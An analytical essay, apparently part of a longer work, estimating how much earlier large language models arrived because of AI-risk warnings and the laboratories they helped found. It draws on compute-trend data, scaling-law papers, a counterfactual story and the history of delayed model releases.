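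AlexNet made deep learning famous, but the field was probably heading the same way without it, and somebody else would probably have had a similar success fairly soon. Sevilla and colleagues point out that other researchers had built networks about as deep by 2010, and that one team's deep networks had already beaten every traditional program in a contest to recognise traffic signs. Specialists in speech recognition largely accepted deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, months before AlexNet won. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, lists a Google network from July 2012 that took slightly more computing to train than AlexNet.

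### Products that needed better networks

Google bought DNNresearch, the company that owned AlexNet, according to eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*. Large internet companies had many uses for neural networks like AlexNet. Google and Facebook earned most of their money from advertising, so predicting even slightly better which advertisement someone would click was worth a lot of money. Search engines similarly had to predict which pages a person wanted from a few typed words. Companies also wanted phones that understood speech and websites that could translate text.

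Some of these products took an enormous amount of computing to train. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models.

| Model | Developer | Published | Main purpose | Training compute (billion billion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | Recognising images | 0.47 |
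| GNMT | Google | September 2016 | Translation | 6,600 |
| Transformer | Google | June 2017 | Translation | 7.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Facebook | May 2018 | Recognising images | 8,700 |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | General language tasks | 18 |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | General language tasks | 280 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | Writing text | 1,900 |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | General language tasks | 33,000 |
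| Meena | Google | January 2020 | Conversation | 110,000 |

GNMT is especially good evidence that a company would train a very large model for an ordinary product. It took more than three times as much computing as GPT-2, which OpenAI published 29 months later. When GNMT appeared, OpenAI was nine months old and had published nothing on that scale. Facebook's image model came out a month before GPT-1 and took nearly 500 times as much computing.

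Advertising seems to have had less direct effect on the size of models. A recommendation model that Facebook published in 2019 took about 4 billion billion FLOP to train, a tiny fraction of what GPT-2 took. Advertising probably contributed more by paying for the data centres and the researchers.

Commercial demand is a better explanation for why companies trained large networks than for why anyone would build a general-purpose language model. A translation service only has to translate, so its owner has little reason to pay for a program that can also write stories. Google could have kept building larger systems for particular products for some time without producing anything like ChatGPT.

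### Baidu's case for scaling

In December 2017 Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which gave evidence that the returns from larger models were predictable. They studied translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character), image recognition and speech recognition. For each task they trained versions of some of the best recent networks on random samples of a dataset, starting with as little as 0.01% of the data and roughly doubling the sample each time. They also searched for the network size that worked best with each sample. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time across many GPUs.

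Once there was enough data for a network to do better than guessing, its error followed a simple formula:

*error ≈ a × m^(−b)*

Here *m* is the amount of training data, *a* is a constant for the task, and *b* determines how quickly the error falls. If *b* is 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a fall of 19 per cent. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the values of *b* that the Baidu researchers measured.

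| Task | *b* | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times as much |

The rows use different measures of error, so comparisons between tasks are only rough. Halving the error may also be impossible for some tasks, because no amount of data can remove all of the error. For instance, nobody can always predict the next word of a sentence.

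Better network designs lowered the error but did not make it fall any faster as the data grew. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress in design often depended on "unreliable epiphany", and they recommended more data and computing as a lower-risk way to improve. A company could use small experiments to estimate how much better a larger model would be, then decide whether the improvement was worth the price. Their stated motive was commercial, since better accuracy improved products, which attracted users and led to more investment.

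The results for language could have encouraged or discouraged a company. Errors fell slowly, so a cautious manager might have concluded that language models were a poor investment. But the errors also fell very reliably, and the internet contained far more text than anyone had yet used.

Other people in the industry noticed the work well before OpenAI published its own scaling laws in 2020. *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, a March 2018 review of the paper, said it could affect some companies' strategies. That September, the paper's lead author gave a conference talk called *Your deep learning applications want scale*.

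However, Baidu doesn't seem to have acted on its discovery very quickly. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and the first larger Baidu language model in Epoch AI's list dates from December 2021. The list leaves out models whose training compute Epoch AI could not estimate, so Baidu may have trained a larger one earlier. Still, Baidu may have known that larger models would be better without thinking an enormous one was worth the money, just as German officials in 1942 judged an atomic bomb feasible but decided not to pay for a large programme.

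### A better way to translate

The transformer, the design behind modern language models, also began with translation. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, so the calculation for the tenth word had to wait for the first nine. A transformer instead uses a method called attention, which calculates how relevant each word is to every other. It can do this for all the words at once during training, which suits GPUs well.

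Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their German system beat the best previous result by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Their French system set a record for a single model after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

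The transformer's main attraction was that it gave better results for less money. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took about a nine-hundredth of the computing that Google had used for GNMT the year before. A cheaper method can also make a large project affordable, and researchers soon put the savings into bigger models. Vaswani and colleagues had already found that the design also worked for analysing grammar, which gave others a reason to try it on more general tasks.

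A year after Google introduced the transformer, OpenAI published GPT-1, which used one. Google followed with BERT, and by early 2020 Facebook, Nvidia and Microsoft had trained transformers with more computing than GPT-2 required. Google's T5 required 17 times as much as GPT-2, and Google's chatbot Meena required about a third as much as GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later.

These later models are weaker evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Google published BERT four months after GPT-1, and the others came after GPT-2, so OpenAI may have influenced all of them. The best evidence that companies were scaling for their own reasons comes from before GPT-1's release in June 2018. By then Google had developed GNMT and the transformer, Baidu had measured the benefits of scale, and Facebook had trained its image model.

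### Which groups had links to AI-risk discourse?

People who feared advanced AI had helped to start or fund both DeepMind and OpenAI. There is no comparable sign that fear influenced GNMT, the transformer or Facebook's image model. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a faster and more accurate way to translate. The researchers might have read Nick Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky without mentioning it, but improving translation already gave them enough reason to do the work.

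Baidu is a more complicated case because its commercial work on speech recognition probably helped OpenAI, a laboratory that fear of AI had helped to create. Hestness and colleagues cite an earlier paper on Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, that reported the same kind of relationship between data and error. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, later moved to OpenAI and probably took some of what he had learned at Baidu with him.

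Sutskever followed a similar path. He worked on AlexNet three years before he helped to found OpenAI, and nothing suggests that he worked on it because he was worried about AI. If OpenAI had never existed, he and Amodei would still have known how to train large networks, and they would probably have trained them for another employer.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but Google's translation researchers worked on a product that the company had wanted for years. We therefore can't assume that everything Google did after 2014 was independent of the warnings, or that DeepMind was responsible for all of it.

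### What happened to training compute

If fear of AI greatly sped up scaling, we might expect training compute to have grown faster after that fear helped create new laboratories. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 important AI systems, going back to 1952, and grouped the systems into three trends.

| Models | Period | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
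| All | 1952 to 2010 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months | 1.5 times |
| Regular-scale | 2010 to 2022 | 6 months | 4 to 9 months | 4.3 times |
| Large-scale | September 2015 to 2022 | 10 months | 8 to 17 months | 2.3 times |

The change around 2010 came too early for DeepMind or OpenAI to have caused it. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, but its first model in Epoch AI's list, a program that played Atari games, dates from December 2013 and used less than a hundredth of AlexNet's compute. OpenAI was not founded until 2015.

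OpenAI can't have started the second change, although that change looks more suspicious than the first. Sevilla and colleagues found that a separate group of models, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time, appeared in late 2015. The first was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, and OpenAI launched two months after AlphaGo's first version. The compute used by the remaining models kept doubling every five or six months, as before.

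DeepMind built AlphaGo after Google had bought the company, and Google could afford far more computing than a start-up. AlphaGo could have been so large because of Google's money, the founders' ambition to build AGI, or the early investments that kept DeepMind going until the purchase. The compute figures would be the same in every case, so we can't simply credit the new trend to DeepMind's founders or to the fears of some of its backers.

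Using DeepMind's models to date the change also risks circular reasoning. If we call 2015 the start of a new era because of AlphaGo, we can't treat that date as separate evidence that DeepMind changed the field. It is better to look at everyone else's models. According to Epoch AI, Google trained a language model in December 2014 with 300 billion billion FLOP, not much less than the 380 billion billion for the first AlphaGo. GNMT later used more than three times as much compute as the AlphaGo version that DeepMind published in January 2016. Very large models would therefore have appeared at about the same time even if DeepMind had trained none.

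Large models may not have followed a separate trend at all. Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large models by eye, then found a threshold that matched their choice, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. OpenAI had earlier analysed only 15 systems, treated them as one trend, and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

A few game-playing programs strongly affect these calculations. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, learned by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, and most of their compute went into generating those games. Epoch AI estimates that each took more than 100,000 billion billion FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. But its longer list gives only 650 billion billion for AlphaGo Zero, perhaps because that figure leaves out the compute used to generate the games. One of the most important data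 points in the series is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 150.

Epoch AI updated the analysis in May 2024 with three times as much data. It found that the compute for notable models had grown about 4.1 times a year since 2010, with no clear break in the trend, though it couldn't rule out an acceleration. Among models that were in the top ten for compute when they came out, growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018. This main estimate for the largest models leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers the later rate to 3.3 times a year.

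Jaime Sevilla was the lead author of the 2022 study and co-wrote the update, so the two are not fully independent. Sevilla also had a link to AI-risk discourse, because Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Holden Karnofsky ran, funded the 2022 work. These connections are not a reason to reject the figures, since the researchers published their data, but their choice of which models to treat as exceptional matters a lot.

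Epoch AI also compared individual companies. The compute used for the top models grew about 5 times a year at OpenAI, 5 times at Google and DeepMind combined, and 7 times at Meta. Meta had the weakest links to AI-risk discourse, so fear of AI was evidently not necessary for rapid growth. The comparison can't show how much difference fear made, though, because the ranges around these estimates are wide and the companies were competing. If competition from OpenAI led Meta to spend more, their growth rates would look similar even though OpenAI had affected both.

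A steady trend can also hide an acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that compute grew quickly before 2018 partly because early experiments were small compared with the computers already available. Larger models needed big, specially built clusters of chips, so growth became harder. Without OpenAI and DeepMind, growth might have slowed even more, in which case they are partly responsible for the steady trend.

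### Cheaper chips or larger budgets?

Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from increased spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The falling price of computing, which people often mention when they say that large models were coming anyway, was important but explains only a small part of that growth. Before 2010, training compute grew at about the same rate as computers improved, which suggests that researchers' budgets changed fairly little.

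According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or about 10,000 in all. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year. Performance per dollar has grown by a factor of only about 1.5 a year since 2023. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could have increased its training compute only about 11 times over in six years.

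The growth in spending also began before 2020. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Companies had to justify spending more on each new model. Google and Facebook could do so, up to a point, with the products they sold. OpenAI had no comparable business in its early years, so its spending depended much more on what its founders and backers believed about AGI.

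Such beliefs could have made the most difference to language models. Between 2017 and 2020, these went from much smaller than the largest game-playing and image models to among the largest models of any kind. Epoch AI found that the compute for notable language models grew about 9.5 times a year after the transformer appeared, roughly twice as fast as for notable models in general. Google invented the transformer and trained several of the largest language models, but OpenAI published a transformer trained for general language tasks before Google did.

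## How much later would large language models have come without those laboratories?

OpenAI was the first to take several of the steps that led from translation software to ChatGPT. Other companies followed within months, or a little over a year at most, but they had OpenAI's results to copy. To estimate how much the laboratories sped up development, we need to know how long those companies would have taken with nobody ahead of them.

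### What OpenAI did first

OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, in February 2019. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers including Dario Amodei published scaling laws for language models, which are formulas for how much a model's errors fall with more parameters, text and computing power. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could do arithmetic, translate or unscramble anagrams from a few examples in its instructions, without extra training. In November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a descendant of GPT-3, to the public.

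| OpenAI's work | Date | Comparable work elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Google's T5, October 2019 | 8 months later |
| Scaling laws | January 2020 | Baidu's scaling paper, December 2017 | 25 months earlier |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 15 months later |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Google's Bard, March 2023 | 4 months later |

These pairs are only roughly comparable. Baidu mostly measured the effect of more data, while OpenAI also worked out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. In April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3, Huawei described a larger model, but had trained it on much less text. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) by the writer Gwern Branwen, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 by May 2022, and Facebook was giving one away.

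ChatGPT's lead was short partly because Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had been reluctant to release. ChatGPT made the large companies care more about such models. In 2022 Branwen predicted that these companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and later called this the essay's most important mistake. ChatGPT was only a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page, but its popularity panicked Google into merging its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to build a competitor.

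Branwen suggests that without ChatGPT, it might have taken GPT-4 or Claude 3 to set off the same panic. Those models came out in March 2023 and March 2024, so ChatGPT may have started the rush about four to fifteen months early. But OpenAI made GPT-4 and Anthropic made Claude 3, so we can't use this comparison to estimate when the rush would have started if neither company had existed.

### Why the followers' lag is a poor guide

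The followers are still close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed models, whose parameters are private. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to get the same score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap at three months.

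A three-month lead doesn't show that everything would have arrived three months later without the leaders. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States did, but that doesn't mean the world's first bomb would have been tested that year without the Manhattan Project.

A follower knows that the technology can be built. Branwen's earlier essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, Wiener wrote, is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer". AI companies that follow can also read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and show investors how much money the leaders make. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, might not exist without the leaders, since it was founded in 2023, after ChatGPT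 had shown that there was a market.

Followers can also train a model on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, people make too much of distillation as an explanation for Chinese progress, and Chinese companies keep up largely because they can build training exercises that resemble the tests in popular indexes. If so, the three-month figure may be too small even as a measure of today's gap. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, found a lag of about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

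Companies may also have reached these scores in private well before they released anything, as Raschka points out. But a more accurate measure of the lag would not help much in estimating how long the followers would have needed by themselves, because they had somebody to copy.

### Did anyone else believe in scaling?

Several companies could have afforded to build GPT-3 in 2020. Branwen estimated that training it cost about $5 million, roughly 1/4,500 of the Manhattan Project's cost after adjusting for inflation. The training used only about twice as much computing as one estimate gives for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained three years earlier.

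In Branwen's view, the other companies did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. This is the idea that fairly simple neural networks will keep becoming more intelligent if people train larger ones on more data, with no need for a fundamentally new design. Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on such a speculative idea. It did build enormous models of another kind, in which only some of the parameters work on each input, but mainly because it hoped to use them in Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by finding the right algorithm for each of the brain's abilities, one at a time, and it was in no hurry because Google paid its bills.

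OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind, so it had little chance of winning by DeepMind's method. That made it more willing to bet on an idea its rivals dismissed. Ilya Sutskever gave a similar explanation for the earlier success of deep learning. He said the ideas already existed, and once there was enough data and computing power, the missing piece was "conviction" that combining them would work.

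The scaling laws were not enough to supply that conviction. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of text. With *C* as the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion calculations a second for a day), the formula Branwen uses is:

*loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)*

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A model with a thousand times as much compute would have a loss of about 1.24, or 28 per cent lower. A manager deciding whether to pay for that model would have known its loss quite precisely, but not what it would be able to do. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities.

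Even people who liked the idea of scaling had doubts. Branwen had looked at the large models from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia and suspected that the benefits of size were beginning to run out, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. If someone so interested in scaling drew that conclusion, managers at those companies could easily have drawn it too. When GPT-3 appeared, many researchers found it disappointing for such a large model.

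Branwen's other evidence is less convincing. On 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3 came out, nobody else had published a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input) with more than 17 billion parameters. But planning, training and describing such a model takes months, so a rival could have started one as soon as it read about GPT-3 and still had nothing to publish by October. Branwen could also see only what companies had made public, and wondered whether Google was already secretly training something similar.

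Branwen thought GPT-3 was unlikely to make many organisations change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Within two years, several had changed it. So the other companies could be persuaded fairly quickly, but they changed their minds because of GPT-3, and we can infer little about what they would have done if OpenAI had never built it.

### Would another company have tried?

One reader replied to Branwen that the argument mattered only in the short term, because models were already growing without OpenAI, hardware was getting cheaper, and no large company could miss that bigger models worked better.

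Google's chatbot Meena came out four months before GPT-3 and took about a third as much computing to train. Epoch AI found that the computing Google and DeepMind used for training grew fivefold a year, which means it tripled about every eight months. At that rate, Google would have matched GPT-3's computing by September 2020, only four months after OpenAI.

That is probably too optimistic. Google might have used the extra computing power for translation or games, and its interest in language models came partly from GPT-1 and GPT-2. Nobody published a comparable model that September, even with GPT-3 to copy. But Meena shows that Google had its own reason to train a large model for conversation, so it is hard to believe it would have ignored the idea for ten years.

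Falling costs also limit how long the delay could have lasted. Branwen cites an estimate that the price of a given level of performance halves every 16 months as hardware and methods improve. At that rate, a model that cost $5 million in early 2020 would cost about $1.25 million by late 2022 and $625,000 by early 2024. A company has to believe in an idea quite strongly to spend $5 million on it, but one curious manager or a well-funded university group could try it for $625,000.

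AlexNet is an example of an idea that was delayed until computing became cheap enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1998 that AI researchers would have to wait for powerful enough computers to become affordable, because the owners of the earliest ones would save them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that had gone on sale at $500 each. Computing power can therefore exist for years without being used for an idea that few people believe in, but once it is cheap enough, only one of those people needs to obtain it.

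Without OpenAI, some of the methods that lowered the price would have come later, so the price would have fallen more slowly. Even if it had halved only every two years, the same model would have cost $1.25 million by early 2024.

### Without the laboratories, or without the warnings?

People often confuse two questions. One is how much later large language models would have come if nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The other is how much later they would have come if nobody had warned that AI could be catastrophic, but the same researchers had been alive and looking for work.

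If the laboratories had never existed, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, and Amodei might have joined him there or kept scaling speech recognition at Baidu. Google would have had far more computing power than OpenAI had in its first years. But to use it, the two researchers would have had to persuade managers who had other uses for it, whereas at OpenAI Sutskever was the research director.

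The first comparable models came 11 to 15 months after GPT-3, from companies that could copy it. With nothing to copy, those companies would presumably have needed longer. On the other hand, Google might have moved faster with OpenAI's researchers on its staff, and more people would have been tempted to try as the price fell. A reasonable guess is that without the three laboratories, a model like GPT-3 would have arrived one to three years later. The delay might have been only a few months if Google had let Sutskever do what he wanted. It would have been five years or more only if every company with enough money had kept ignoring an experiment that was getting cheaper.

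Removing only the warnings would probably cause a shorter delay than removing the laboratories, because somebody might have founded similar laboratories anyway. Shane Legg feared AGI but also wanted people to build it, and Sam Altman recruited researchers by inviting them to build it. To use invented numbers, if there was an even chance that an ambitious start-up like OpenAI would have appeared on time without any warnings, and if its absence would have delayed large language models by two years, then the expected delay is one year. Whatever the real numbers are, the expected delay without the warnings can't be longer than the delay without the laboratories, unless the warnings also held AI back, because the warnings could have sped up scaling through the laboratories only to the extent that the laboratories needed them.

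There is little evidence that belief in scaling depended on fear of AI. Branwen lists five people who expected something like the deep learning boom when almost everyone else dismissed it: Moravec, Sutskever, Legg, Amodei and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Legg and Amodei were worried about AI from early on. But Moravec based his forecasts on the falling price of computing, and Sutskever worked on AlexNet before OpenAI existed.

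### A quiet timeline

The most detailed description of a world without the warnings is a work of fiction, David Manheim's *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, published in October 2025. In the story, Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis or Altman, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and no one takes AGI seriously outside science fiction.

Researchers still build AlexNet in this world, and the transformer still comes out of work on translation. By 2021 cloud companies are quietly selling models somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which they call "Language Parroting Systems". The models handle customer service and negotiate with suppliers, and for several years nobody thinks of making them much larger. Hobbyists are the first to notice that training on far more data helps, but they can't afford to take this very far. The large companies copy the idea. By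 2025 somebody has trained a model with as much computing as GPT-3.5, and models the size of GPT-4 arrive in 2026, both about three years later than in reality.

After that the companies catch up very fast, because chips have improved and a large model costs much less than it did in our world. By 2028 the delay has shrunk from three years to roughly one, and the companies have nearly caught up with the timeline in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in which AI overtakes people in about 2027.

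The companies in the story are also much less careful. Early on, they see little reason to pay for training on people's judgements of what makes a good answer, and they leave customers to deal with harmful output. When an automated agent does something terrible, they respond by adding another dashboard. By the time anyone asks what will happen if the models become more capable, agents already run much of the economy. Manheim argues that removing the warnings might have given people more time, but nobody would have used it to prepare.

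A commenter on the story guessed that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like ours. Different companies might be leading, and AI in 2025 might be "perhaps 6 months to a year" behind. People already knew about thinking machines from philosophy classes, science fiction and the chess computer Deep Blue, and writers such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's introductions had sped up AI development slightly, but that others would have made similar ones a bit later or less well.

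Manheim replied that people who argue this way don't take counterfactuals seriously, because they assume that technology is predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. He said that solar power, for example, was available but people abandoned it for a couple of decades.

Microsoft is a poor example for his argument, because it built the largest model of its kind before GPT-3, with 17 billion parameters. But it had invested in OpenAI the year before, so we can't be sure it would have built the model on its own. Solar power is not a close parallel either, because it had to compete with cheap electricity from other sources, whereas Google and Baidu already had uses for software that understood language and were paying people to improve it.

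Manheim and the commenter also imagined different worlds. The commenter removed a few writers, while Manheim removed the writers, three companies and almost everyone else's interest in AGI, so it isn't surprising that he got a longer delay. Neither of them calculated the delay. Manheim wrote that his story was not evidence, and the commenter called six months to a year a "leading guess". The story shows how a long delay might happen, and the guess shows that somebody familiar with the subject can find a short one more plausible.

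### Catching up

Manheim's story raises the possibility that the delay would shrink over time. If a late start leads to faster growth, a model like GPT-3 could arrive two years late and a much more advanced one almost on time, so a single figure for the delay would be misleading.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory trains its first large model with one unit of computing, and that the largest models then use four times as much each year. Without the laboratory, another company trains the first such model two years later, also with one unit. By then the laboratory would have been using 4 × 4 = 16 units, so the second company is behind by a factor of 16. If its computing also grows fourfold a year, it stays two years behind. If its computing grows eightfold a year, that factor halves each year and the company catches up in four years.

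| Years after the laboratory would have started | Compute with the laboratory | Compute without it | Gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 16 times | 2 years |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 8 times | 18 months |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 4 times | 1 year |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | None | None |

The last column shows how much later the world without the laboratory reaches a given amount of compute. It gets to 64 units in year 4, for example, when the laboratory would have got there in year 3. More generally, if the original growth rate is *g*, the latecomer's is *h* and the initial delay is *D*:

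*years to catch up = D × log g ÷ (log h − log g)*

The answer depends heavily on the latecomer's growth rate. At sixteenfold a year, catching up takes two years. At sixfold it takes nearly seven.

This could reconcile the commenter's guess with a longer delay at the start. If GPT-3 had come two years later, in 2022, and growth had then been eightfold a year, AI would have been only six months behind by 2025. The disagreement with Manheim would remain, because the delay in his story is still three years in 2025.

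Eightfold growth is plausible for a while. Language models grew faster than that after the transformer appeared, and a latecomer in 2022 could have trained its first few models on machines already bought for other purposes.

Money would become a problem later. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, so increasing compute eightfold in a year requires more than five times the spending. Suppose the laboratory's first model would have cost $5 million. Two years later, the same computing would cost about $2.2 million. The latecomer would then have to increase its spending on a single model from $2.2 million to about $1.8 billion in four years, while the laboratory would have had six years to reach the same sum. Google could afford that, but its managers would have to approve each large increase soon after the last, with less time to find out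 whether customers wanted the results.

Chip supply is probably a harder limit. The calculation assumes that chips would be just as good and plentiful in year 6 without the laboratory, but orders from AI companies helped pay for better chips and the factories that make them. If large models had started two years later, many of those orders would have come later too, and the latecomer would have needed an enormous number of chips from an industry that had not prepared to make them.

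*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* distinguishes delays that people can make up from ones they can't. If the wrong person is in charge or investors lose their nerve, researchers can catch up later as long as hardware has kept improving. Damage to chip production may last much longer. Branwen gives the example of hard drive prices, which never returned to their earlier trend after factories in Thailand flooded.

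Manheim's companies avoid the shortage because of a second change to history. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, car production problems during the pandemic and pressure from European regulators lead ASML to license its technology to several other firms, so the companies can all expand at once by 2026. This change has nothing to do with whether anyone warned about AI. If ASML had kept its monopoly, as it has in reality, the companies would have had to wait for its machines and might still have been well behind in 2028.

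## Did the same warnings also slow AI down?

The guess that large language models would have come one to three years later without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts only what those laboratories did to bring the models forward. Warnings about AI may also have made laboratories wait. To find the overall effect on the date, we have to subtract the waiting:

*net acceleration = time brought forward − time held back*

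The speed-up and the delay have to be measured for the same event. Suppose fear of AI leads people to found a laboratory two years earlier than anyone otherwise would have, and the laboratory then keeps its finished chatbot private for six months. The public gets the chatbot 18 months early, but the laboratory's researchers have it two years early and can start on the next one before the release.

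A delayed release can still slow research indirectly. If ChatGPT had come out later, for example, OpenAI's rivals would probably have started hurrying later too.

### Finished models that companies kept back

| Model | The company had it by | The public could use it from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI) | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard | 22 months |
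| Claude, first version (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | About a year |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Safety concerns best explain the delay. Sharing a finished model costs almost nothing, and OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 away, so it wasn't saving money or protecting a product. It may have enjoyed the publicity, since newspapers were keen to write about a program too dangerous to release, but publicity doesn't explain why it spent months studying misuse with outside researchers.

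The delay barely slowed research. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in a paper on the first day, and by August two recent Brown University graduates had trained their own full-size copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Google published the much larger T5 before OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2. Within OpenAI, Dario Amodei treated the danger as a reason to train larger models sooner.

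Google waited much longer, but mostly for other reasons. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a chatbot that made things up would put a large company's reputation at far more risk than a start-up's. Answering a question with a chatbot also cost several times as much as an ordinary search. Google's managers did raise safety, but they seem to have meant offensive, unfair or false answers, which had embarrassed other companies, rather than the catastrophes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom wrote about. Once ChatGPT became popular, Google had Bard ready for the public in less than four months. It still had not solved the problem of false answers, so it probably went ahead because of competition.

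If Google had released LaMDA in May 2021 and the public had liked it as much as ChatGPT, the commercial rush might have started 18 months earlier. That may be the longest delay in the table, and warnings of catastrophe contributed little to it. Google's caution also drove people away. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left in 2021 to start Character.AI, which opened its chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT.

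Anthropic's delay is easier to connect with fear of AI. Amodei, its chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. In March 2023 the company had given a somewhat different reason, saying that it did not want to speed up AI progress and was offering Claude now that the model was less far ahead of what the public could already use. The timing fits that reason a little better, because Claude came out less than four months after ChatGPT. Anthropic was also a young company with few customers, and may have needed some of that time to prepare a product.

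Releasing Claude six months earlier would have meant September 2022, two or three months before ChatGPT. Even if Anthropic could have released it in the spring, it would have beaten ChatGPT by at most about eight months. Holding it back can't have delayed the rush for longer than that, because OpenAI started it anyway. Anthropic's own work continued because its researchers could still use Claude. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It may have done so with Claude, but a company can give up revenue without delaying the technology.

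Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked outside forecasters how the release might speed up AI development. According to the safety report published with the model, the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the pressure on other companies to hurry. OpenAI had already spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer, and it released the model in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months.

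### The call for a pause in 2023

Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No major laboratory announced a pause.

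Work on new models continued in the six months after the letter, although nobody released one clearly better than GPT-4. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but the letter need not be the reason, because OpenAI had taken nearly three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out, so the letter didn't prompt him to start it, but he still went ahead and announced the company in July after signing.

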